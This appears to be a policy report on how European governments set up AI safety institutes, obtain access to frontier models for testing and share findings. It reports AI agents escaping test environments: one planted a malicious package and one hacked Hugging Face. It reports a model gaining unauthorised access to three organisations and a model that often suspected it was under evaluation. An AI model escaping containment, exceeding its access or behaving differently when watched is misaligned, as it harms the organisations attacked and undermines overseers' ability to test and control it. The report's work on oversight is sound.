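| Legal form | Unit of the ministry | Group of four existing bodies | Nucleus of two agencies; permanent form undecided |
| Staff | More than 250 | No published figure | No published figure |
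| Annual budget | £66 million | No published figure | No published figure |

### Choosing the mandate

A government could limit its institute to cybersecurity. The council's decision in Germany suggested this focus. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* describes the goal as assessing how advanced models affect the country's cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because attackers already use AI, the state already employs people who understand attacks, and test results are fairly clear, since an agent either gets into the target system or does not.

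KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, bases its case for an institute entirely on the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The association, which represents German AI companies, also wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI tools for detecting and repelling attacks. That is a reasonable goal, but an institute that developed them would have less time to test other developers' models.

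A cybersecurity mandate would leave out biological weapons and loss of control. An institute that tests for biological risk needs biologists with security clearance, and must keep its test questions secret, since a good question may itself reveal dangerous information. This is expensive, but a released pathogen, unlike a software flaw, cannot be patched. No established authority is responsible for loss of control. The police look for culprits and Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, looks for attackers, but there may be neither when an AI agent escapes its operator's control.

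The German government has already gone further than the council's starting point. The digital ministry cited recent incidents and increasingly concrete risks of loss of control when it launched DE-AISI, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

The main dispute in Germany is how much wider the institute's mandate should be. Bitkom wants what it calls a research-only mandate, limited to threats to national security and sovereignty. The four threats it lists are offensive cyber capabilities, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would exclude employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies deal with them. It would also exclude AI competitiveness and data centres, so that politicians could not use the institute for industrial policy.

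According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute's remit to extend to privacy, ethics and human oversight, and to the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Three of them, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, developed a detailed concept with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA security research centre. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* quotes Baum as saying that the institute should bring existing work together, with links to standards bodies, AI companies, science and the authorities, rather than be another centre.

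One argument for the broad mandate is that badly designed AI in hospitals or job centres can harm many people long before anyone builds a weapon with a frontier model. Testing ordinary and frontier AI also takes some of the same skills, such as judging whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. France's LNE has tested ordinary AI systems for years.

Even so, Bitkom's list is the better starting point. The AI Act already makes market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights bodies responsible for supervising AI in hospitals and workplaces, though they are starting slowly. Nobody else in Germany has the job of finding out whether a new model can help make a nerve agent. Britain narrowed its institute's remit in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Bitkom has an interest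 in what DE-AISI tests, because its members include companies whose products would be tested, but its list does include the risks that would embarrass those companies most.

A mandate also has to define which models the institute studies, even if it can't get access to all of them. Pralle and colleagues argue against copying the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, because some specialised models outside it could be just as dangerous. Genome language models, for example, learn from DNA sequences and might help someone design a pathogen. The definition should cover openly available models as well as proprietary ones. They acknowledge that a very wide definition would overstretch a small staff.

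The limits matter to developers as much as to the staff. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model wants to know whether it is dealing with scientists or with a body that might later take on regulatory tasks. Germany has said that DE-AISI will not regulate, but also that it will expand into new subjects, assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, and pass security findings to business and civil society. It has not set limits on any of these activities.

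### Choosing the host

France's institute, INESIA, is led jointly by the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The SGDSN already handles classified material and coordinates several ministries, so INESIA can warn one ministry without first going through another minister's office. The drawback is that a security secretariat is used to secrecy, while scientists want to publish. The DGE may offset this a little, since it deals with companies every day.

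A technology ministry, which Britain chose, is closer to researchers and AI companies but must win the attention of the security ministries. Bitkom reports that the British institute has managed this and that other departments now regularly ask it for advice. An interior ministry has the attention of the security ministries but is further from researchers and AI companies, and it would give the institute the same trust problem that BSI has.

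Germany put both the digital and the interior ministry in charge of its institute, because each supervises one of the agencies that form its core. Bitkom wants the digital ministry clearly to lead, with the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved. Bitkom is probably right. Two ministers can jointly oversee an institute that writes reports, but joint oversight is harder when the institute finds something alarming and someone must quickly decide whom to tell.

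### Choosing the legal form

The simplest form is a unit inside a ministry. Its staff can get security clearance through the usual process. A minister can create the unit without legislation, but can redirect it just as easily. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch recommends stable funding and freedom to publish inconvenient findings as partial protection against such redirection.

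A group of existing bodies, like France's INESIA, is quick to form and has expertise that took decades to build. But each member keeps its own head, pay scale and priorities. If France has a bad month of cyberattacks, specialists from ANSSI, its cybersecurity agency, will presumably leave their evaluations to help.

The opposite option is an independent public authority established by its own law. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, called for a French authority that would rigorously evaluate the most advanced AI and help companies manage its risks, with an evaluation centre as a first step in 2024. INESIA resembles that centre but came a year later than proposed. An authority is harder for a new government to dismantle, but founding one takes a parliamentary majority and often several years, and its staff are normally on public pay scales.

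For Germany, Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues favour a fourth form, a limited liability company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. The work would remain a state task, carried out through a company. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information.

Their precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. It is a GmbH with a law of its own, the SPRIND Act of 2023, which loosens two rules that would otherwise hamper a testing institute:

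1. **Pay.** Bodies that live on federal money may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. German officials call this the *Besserstellungsverbot*. Section 5 of the SPRIND Act lets the company itself make exceptions where there are compelling reasons, so that it can finish a salary negotiation before the candidate goes elsewhere.
2. **Budget.** Federal money normally has to be spent within the year and for the purpose that parliament approved. Section 3(2) lets SPRIND carry over 30% of its annual allocation and move it between approved purposes. A testing institute could use this if, say, a new kind of model appeared in October and made its plans for the year obsolete.

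Neither freedom comes automatically with a GmbH. Bitkom thinks the cabinet could found the company by its own decision, but parliament would have to pass a law to exempt it from the pay rule and, in time, to give it access to classified information. SPRIND started work in 2019 and got its freedoms only at the end of 2023. If Germany founds the company first and postpones the law, DE-AISI could spend its most important years unable to hire the people it needs.

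The British case suggests that an institute's legal form matters less than the exemptions it receives. Britain's institute is an ordinary part of a ministry, but the government allowed it to pay more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German public law could allow the same. If it could, a GmbH's main remaining advantage would be its distance from the two agencies in the nucleus.

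### Pay, money and location

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants the institute to have "top expertise from world-leading experts", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Such people are expensive to hire, and Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's finding that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen 45% since 2023. The top grade of the German federal pay scale pays roughly €100,000 a year, while the British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies pay far more than either.

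Governments will not outbid AI developers for staff, but Bitkom expects the mission, fast decisions and good colleagues to attract the best candidates, as long as the salary is not insultingly low. It therefore wants Germany to first hire a technical director with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. DE-AISI instead started with staff from two agencies. This let work start within weeks of the decision, but a well-known researcher may not want to take over a team that someone else picked.

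German budget proposals follow the British figure of £66 million a year, which Bitkom converts to more than €76 million. They range from €60 million to €75 million or more. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, but wants the government to release the money in stages as the institute hires staff. This would prevent the institute from receiving its full budget before it has people to use it. It might also put off the first candidates, who will want to know the money is certain before they leave a secure job.

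These sums are large compared with what Germany spends on AI supervision. The Bundestag's printed version of the government's bill to implement the AI Act estimated the Federal Network Agency's direct staff costs for its new tasks at €3.678 million a year. An institute with €75 million would have about twenty times that, though its budget would also have to pay for computing and research.

Smaller countries can also use the British figures as a rough guide. £66 million for 250 people is about £264,000 a head, including computing and research grants. At that rate, a team of 50 would cost around €15 million a year. A team that small would probably cost more per head, because secure computers and testing software cost much the same for a small team as for a large one. The budget would also need to cover containment and monitoring, because testing can cause incidents, as the British institute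 found in July 2026.

In Germany, the institute's location attracted more politicians than any other choice, though it ought to be the easiest one. Munich, Darmstadt, Saarbrücken and Berlin all competed, and Dresden had advocates too. Saarbrücken had a serious case because it has a university with a strong computer science department, DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branches of both agencies in the institute's nucleus. The Saarland also offered to pay the rent for a while, and Germany has a long tradition of spreading federal institutions around the country.

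The government chose Berlin for the first phase, to keep the institute near the ministries it advises. Pralle and colleagues agree with the choice, because much of the work will be urgent briefings, some of them classified. The government gave similar reasons when it moved the BND's headquarters from Bavaria to Berlin. But it has not settled the location for the second phase, and the Saarland intends to try again to host the institute. Until the government decides, DE-AISI's recruits have to accept jobs without knowing whether they will stay in Berlin.

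### Keeping the institute apart from the regulators

A developer will show a national institute an unreleased model only if it expects to learn something and trusts that nobody will use the results against it.

In Germany, that trust may be hard to maintain because both agencies in the nucleus are enforcers, the Federal Network Agency under the AI Act and BSI under the NIS2 law. Pralle and colleagues describe what a developer might fear if it gave DE-AISI early access to a model and the testers found a way round the safeguards. The Federal Network Agency could not punish the company for that, but it could use the finding in a request to the European Commission, which can. The company would have supplied evidence against itself, so next time it might wait until the model was on sale and let DE-AISI test the public version.

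The developers are not hostile to the idea of an institute. OpenAI is lobbying for one in Germany, according to its August entry in the lobby register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). Industry is not alone in wanting the institute kept separate from the regulators. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira, a German non-profit that studies AI risks, asked for an independent scientific institute without regulatory tasks. The German government has accepted this separation. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes the institute, DE-AISI, as a "think and do tank" and not a regulator.

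But calling it that does not separate the files or the people who read them. Article 35 of Germany's constitution obliges public authorities to assist one another, so an informal promise of confidentiality may not hold if a colleague in the same building makes an official request. Pralle and colleagues propose that DE-AISI share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about a particular developer. A separate GmbH with its own staff and servers would make this rule much easier to follow.

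Wählisch has the opposite worry, that an institute barred from sharing its findings can do excellent research that changes nothing. An institute that criticises a company too loudly may also lose access to its next model. Companies can mention government testing in their own reports without revealing what the testers found or whether the company's response satisfied them.

The two worries conflict, but a government can largely address both if it writes the rules before the first test. The institute could report its findings to the developer first and agree a deadline for fixing any problems. If the danger is grave and the developer does nothing, the institute would inform BSI and the AI Office, under criteria that every developer has read beforehand. Developers could accept this narrow exception more easily than uncertainty about when the institute would disclose its findings. The institute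 should also insist on the right to publish its own short summary once a model is on sale. Germany does not appear to have published any such rules yet.

France separates its institute, INESIA, less sharply from regulators. INESIA includes ANSSI, which supervises the security of critical operators, and PEReN, which helps regulators, and its tasks include support for the AI Act. It can therefore share worrying results fairly informally with the officials who might act on them. It is not publicly known whether this has made any developer trust INESIA less.

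### Member states without an institute

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is a regulator, though it is sometimes grouped with AI safety institutes because it was the first AI agency in any member state when it was founded in 2023. A developer that shared confidential information with AESIA would be giving it to the body that enforces the rules. Spain chose the agency's location through a contest between cities, which A Coruña won, as part of a policy of moving state bodies out of Madrid. If Spain also wanted an evaluation institute, it would do better to found a separate one than to enlarge AESIA.

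Italy endorsed the Seoul statement but does not appear to have set up a safety institute. Its cybersecurity agency supervises the AI market, so a testing unit there would raise the same doubts as the German nucleus. Italy's AI institute in Turin works on industrial applications. The Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland do not appear to have founded a safety institute either, although Denmark funds a research centre on AI in society.

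Copying the British institute would be a poor use of money for most of these countries. A team of ten or twenty people in a university or research agency could read what other institutes publish, explain it to ministers and run the few tests that nobody abroad will run. A Finnish team, for instance, could check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Finnish as in English, or whether an agent can break into the software that Finnish municipalities use. The Nordic countries could also share one institute, though they would first have to agree on where to put it.

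## Getting access to frontier models for testing

A safety institute's findings depend on which version of a model it gets to test. Developers give different people different versions, and test results for one version can be badly misleading about another. The AI Act does not let EU member states force a developer to hand over a frontier model. It lets the European Commission do so within limits, but the Commission does not appear to have used this power as of early December 2026.

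### What each level of access shows

Anyone can test a model through its public website or programming interface (API). Testers can learn what a criminal could get from the model as an ordinary customer, and how hard it is to bypass its safeguards. They need no special agreement, though they may have to ask the developer not to close their accounts for asking dangerous questions. But they can't start until the model is on sale, and the results may understate the danger, since a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

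Some developers give vetted customers a model with looser safeguards. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, approved security specialists get fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check patches. The safeguards still block requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. OpenAI also gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. An agency with this kind of access can search its own country's software for flaws, but cannot fully measure how much the model would help an attacker.

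With pre-release access, the developer shares a model before customers can use it, often as a checkpoint (a copy saved during training). The developer can then delay the release or strengthen the model's safeguards in response to the test findings, and the government has time to warn hospitals and banks. But the model may change before release, so the findings may not hold for the released version.

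Testers learn the most about a model's abilities from a version without safeguards. It shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. Developers have good reason to share this version with very few people, because a leaked copy would be dangerous.

An institute can download an openly available model, remove its safeguards and test it without asking for permission. These models are usually less capable than the best proprietary ones, but any member state could use them to train its testers.

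How much testers can use a model matters too, as the British AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks that required breaking into target systems to retrieve hidden "flags". No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

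Each of these attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. A tester with a much smaller token limit would have found the model less capable.

The institute also acknowledged that its tests did not establish whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial plant. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. An agency that had tested the model only in April might have wrongly reassured the operators of power stations.

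### Asking a developer

Because a developer can decline or stop at any time, a national institute should settle the details of its access before the first test:

- Which versions it gets, with which safeguards, and how long before release.
- How much it may use them, and whether it sees the model's reasoning as well as its answers.
- Where the tests run, and who is responsible if an agent escapes.
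- Whether the developer may read the testers' questions.
- Who sees the findings, and when the institute may publish.

Anthropic's experience shows why the third point matters. A misconfigured test let Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reach the open internet, where it tried to place a malicious package in a public software library, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A developer will want to know that a state tester can do better. On the fourth point, the institute worries that if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read test questions that the state wants to keep secret, such as those on biological weapons.

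### How the Commission can demand access

The Commission needs no agreement. Its powers over general-purpose models build on one another:

1. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which is voluntary.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
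3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or withholds access to its model. The developer may reply before the Commission decides, and can ask the Court of Justice to review the fine.

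National governments could also get access through Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A national institute's staff could probably qualify, but they would be working for the Commission and could not freely share the results with their own government.

These powers are weakest before release, when testers most want access, because the Act does not cover testing before a model reaches the EU market. heise's *Anthropic*, an article on Mythos Preview, reported that the EU had no legal way to reach a model that Anthropic did not offer there. Stan, however, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release.

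The answer may differ for Mythos 5, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public, with more restrictions, as Fable 5. Once Fable 5 was on sale in the EU, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the underlying model was not on the EU market. The Commission would have a harder time demanding access to an unreleased successor, though it could argue that the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks already applies during development.

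### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used Article 91 on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), which describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The Commission aimed the second set especially at companies that had stayed away from voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training content.

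On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its powers partly depend on that.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. It is unclear whether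 these requests were part of the August batch.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. OpenAI could argue that its agent was still in testing, and the Act excludes testing before release. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This reading would be more useful for preventing accidents, but no court has ruled on the question.

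The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but there is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under Article 101. Four months is a short time to complete either. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate, an evaluation would be the natural next step.

### Mythos, April to June: Britain tests while the EU negotiates

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell openly because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Instead, it shared the model with selected organisations under Project Glasswing. According to heise, these were at first twelve technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 others. The British institute also got early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says one advantage the institute had was that it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models, because it had run the same cyber tests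 since 2023.

Of eight European cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked about their access, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, heise reported. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said in April that the talks had given the agency some insight into how the model worked, but that the agency had not been able to test it. The French cybersecurity organisation Campus Cyber (2026) had to rely on the British results. It thought the jump in performance was probably real, but wanted an independent European check.

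On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not produced access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

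OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own models that could find software flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks, said the company had also begun contacting member states.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The Next Web attributes the change to pressure from the Commission, the eurozone's finance ministers and the European Central Bank, which had learned that Mythos had found flaws in widely used financial software. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used its model there.

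The French MP Lemoine raised the same worry in *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, which asked the government whether France had a position in the ENISA talks and what it would refuse to let the model examine. Lemoine warned that letting a company under American law scan sensitive systems could reveal the country's weaknesses to it. This is a reasonable objection to using Mythos on military networks, but not to testing it on a simulated network, which contains no real secrets.

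### Mythos, June to November: the US government steps in

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, and *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* (Defence Industry Europe) reports that this included citizens of Britain and America's other closest intelligence partners. Some analysts attributed the order to both security concerns and political disagreements between Anthropic and the administration.

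Accounts differ on what ENISA lost under the US order. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, wrote that the order had cut the agency off, while some companies kept the earlier Mythos Preview. But ENISA was still negotiating its terms, so the order probably interrupted those negotiations before the agency had begun using the model.

The US government widened its control over the next few weeks. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, the first request of its kind before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. By 18 July, both companies reportedly needed government approval for their lists of early users (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

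The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 from 1 July. This did not help ENISA, because Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. *Dependance Day ?* (2026), a note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, called the episode a tipping point for Europe and argued for greater digital autonomy. Achieving that autonomy would take years, but European agencies needed to test these models within weeks.

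On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. According to Techzine, ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to vetted organisations on 1 September. The British institute reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

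ENISA, like the British institute, has its access by agreement. BDM misleadingly presents ENISA's testing as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the developer's own duties. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission.

Britain's position then weakened further. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. An official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing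 the models with partners. The institute could still test the versions sold to the public, but only after their release.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with the UK AI Security Institute (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. It found that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Even with early access, testers may therefore not see how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

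### Which member states had access

No agency of an EU member state appears to have publicly confirmed testing Mythos or an unreleased version of any other frontier model. The countries that OpenAI contacted in May and any terms they agreed are also not public. Some may have kept their access secret, which would be normal for an intelligence service.

| Body | Access to Mythos | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
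| British AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview from April, a newer checkpoint in May, reportedly not 5.1, a pre-release version of 5.2 in the autumn | By agreement; details unpublished |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September; not 5.1 | By agreement; defensive use only |
| AI Office | None by May; none confirmed since | May demand access under Article 92 |
| Germany's BSI | Talks only, as of April | None known |
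| Other national agencies in the EU | None confirmed | None known |

ENISA's access may not help the member states. A national agency cannot expect ENISA to run the tests it requests, and the agreement with Anthropic may limit what ENISA can share.

### What persuades a developer

The British institute got access first because of its technical skill, and its published results gave outsiders some reason to believe Anthropic's claims about its model. France's INESIA and Germany's DE-AISI would have to earn similar trust despite their ties to regulators.

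Commercial rivalry helped the EU get access to frontier models at least as much as its law did. OpenAI offered the Commission a model in May, almost three months before the Commission could have demanded one, while Anthropic was resisting. The offer let OpenAI present itself as the more helpful American company.

The effect of legal compulsion is harder to judge. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came 39 days after the Commission gained its powers, but Anthropic had already offered it in May. The powers may have sped up the negotiations or made no difference. A developer that shares a model only to avoid a fine will probably give the minimum, such as ordinary access with every safeguard in place. A developer that cooperates willingly may also provide early checkpoints and help from its engineers.

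But voluntary cooperation is not always enough. In October, Plattner called the AI companies' voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The Commission's powers are best kept for cases where cooperation fails, so it should be ready to run an evaluation at short notice.

The US government's consent came to matter more than any of this. The British institute had the skill and the companies' trust, but it still lost early access for some weeks at the White House's request. The Commission could in theory fine Anthropic for withholding a model that Washington had forbidden it to share. But an American company would probably obey its own government and, if necessary, stop selling the model in the EU, so European testers would still not have it.

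A national government can have its institute publish good tests of open and publicly available models, so that developers have a reason to want the institute's opinion. It can nominate its specialists as experts for the Commission's evaluations. Its diplomats can also ask the US government to treat European testers as it now treats British ones, preferably together with other member states, since a small country has little to offer alone.

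A government also needs somewhere safe to run the tests. The Commission and ENISA are building a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Techzine says the platform should be ready by the end of 2026. It is not yet clear whether national institutes will be able to use it. Governments should ask for access before the Commission settles the rules, because few of them could afford to build an equivalent.

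## Sharing tests and findings with other governments

Most member states will never test a frontier model before its release, and even Britain's institute cannot test every model for every danger. Governments can partly make up for this by sharing methods and results. EU law allows member states to do so, provided they make no binding commitments on matters the EU already regulates.

### What a member state may sign

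The Court of Justice broadly interprets Article 3(2) TFEU, which gives the EU alone the power to conclude international agreements that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". In a 2014 case about a planned convention on broadcasters' rights, it held that a treaty can affect EU rules without contradicting them if it falls within an area those rules already largely cover. The AI Act covers the sale of general-purpose models, so Germany could not sign a treaty with Britain that kept new models off both countries' markets until both had tested them.

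The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024, and the EU will carry it out mainly through the AI Act.

Article 3(2) concerns agreements that are binding under international law. A joint statement by ministers or a memorandum between two institutes creates no legal obligations, so a member state can sign one by itself. But the partner can stop cooperating at any time, and the member state cannot challenge that in court.

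Even without a treaty, a member state must not undermine the EU's position abroad. In 2010 the Court found that Sweden had breached its duty of loyalty to the EU by proposing on its own that an international convention restrict the chemical PFOS while the EU was still working out a common position. A government that campaigned abroad for rules on releasing models could breach the same duty if the EU was preparing its own proposal. Comparing test methods with other governments carries little of this risk.

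Governments can also make some binding agreements on national security. They routinely sign treaties on how each will protect the other's classified information, and such a treaty can cover a classified evaluation of an AI model as well as a report on terrorism.

### What governments have promised each other

Cooperation between institutes goes back to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, which the EU and ten countries endorsed in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories "intend to coordinate" their efforts and share an "ambition" to develop a network, but the statement does not commit them to share findings. The closest it comes is a list of steps they "may" take, which includes sharing "information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate".

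The agreements that followed between pairs of countries vary more than their similar titles suggest:

| Parties | Date | What they said they would do |
|---|---|---|
| UK and United States | April 2024 | Test models jointly, share research insights and access to models, exchange staff |
| UK and Australia | 2026 | Share information on capabilities, risks and testing; do joint research; support the international network |
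| UK and Germany | 30 June 2026 | Share best practice on evaluation, align research priorities, exchange knowledge and expertise |
| France and Germany | 17 July 2026 | Share best practice, exchange knowledge and expertise, contribute to European efforts |

Only the UK-US partnership, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, mentions sharing access to models. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* contains no promise to run joint tests or share the results of any particular test. According to the Direction générale du Trésor's *Brèves numériques* (2026), France's economic service in London also noted that the statement had no budget or timetable, unlike the UK and Germany's December 2025 announcements on quantum technology. The vagueness is understandable, since DE-AISI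 did not open until two months later.

In the same statement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the cooperation reflected "the competences attributed to the EU AI Office". German and British testers can therefore compare ways of measuring a model's hacking skills, but only the Commission can decide whether the developer has met its duties under the AI Act. This division lets a member state cooperate with a country outside the EU without entering the area that Article 3(2) protects.

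The Franco-German text is a paragraph in the German government's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026), and its wording is almost the same as the British text's. The two governments also issued a separate statement that day, describing their partnership as a complement to EU and UN frameworks, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The partnership involves several ministries as well as the two institutes, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Having several ministries involved could help a warning reach the right minister, or slow it down.

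France and Britain have worked together for longer, but have published less about testing. In early 2024 the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* announced a partnership between the British institute and Inria, which later became part of INESIA. In July 2025 the two countries' leaders promised to lead Europe "on safely harnessing AI" and to link their supercomputers, according to the UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration*. The declaration does not mention joint evaluations. ICT Business' *UK and France Sign Several Partnerships on AI and Supercomputing* refers to a commitment to technical work on frontier AI and national security. No Franco-British agreement on testing particular models appears to be public.

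Germany has also signed a declaration of intent with Canada, which Wildberger said would deepen cooperation on AI security and computing capacity (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The latest such statement, the Paris Declaration of November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

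Such declarations are still useful because officials can spend working time on a foreign partner and know whom to call. But they do not give a government the right to see test results.

### The international network

The institutes founded a network in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

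The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) did not list Germany or Italy as members in July 2026, although both had endorsed the Seoul statement. Germany does not appear to have joined since. Pralle and colleagues conclude from Germany's joint statements with Britain and France that the German institute, DE-AISI, is supposed to join. In early August, DE-AISI was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office.

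France and the EU are both members of the network, so France is in effect represented twice. INESIA represents France, and the AI Office represents the EU. Neither speaks for the other, and both have contributed to the same tests. This causes no legal difficulty because the network only compares methods and makes no rules. France can work directly with foreign testers, while EU states without a seat must rely on the AI Office.

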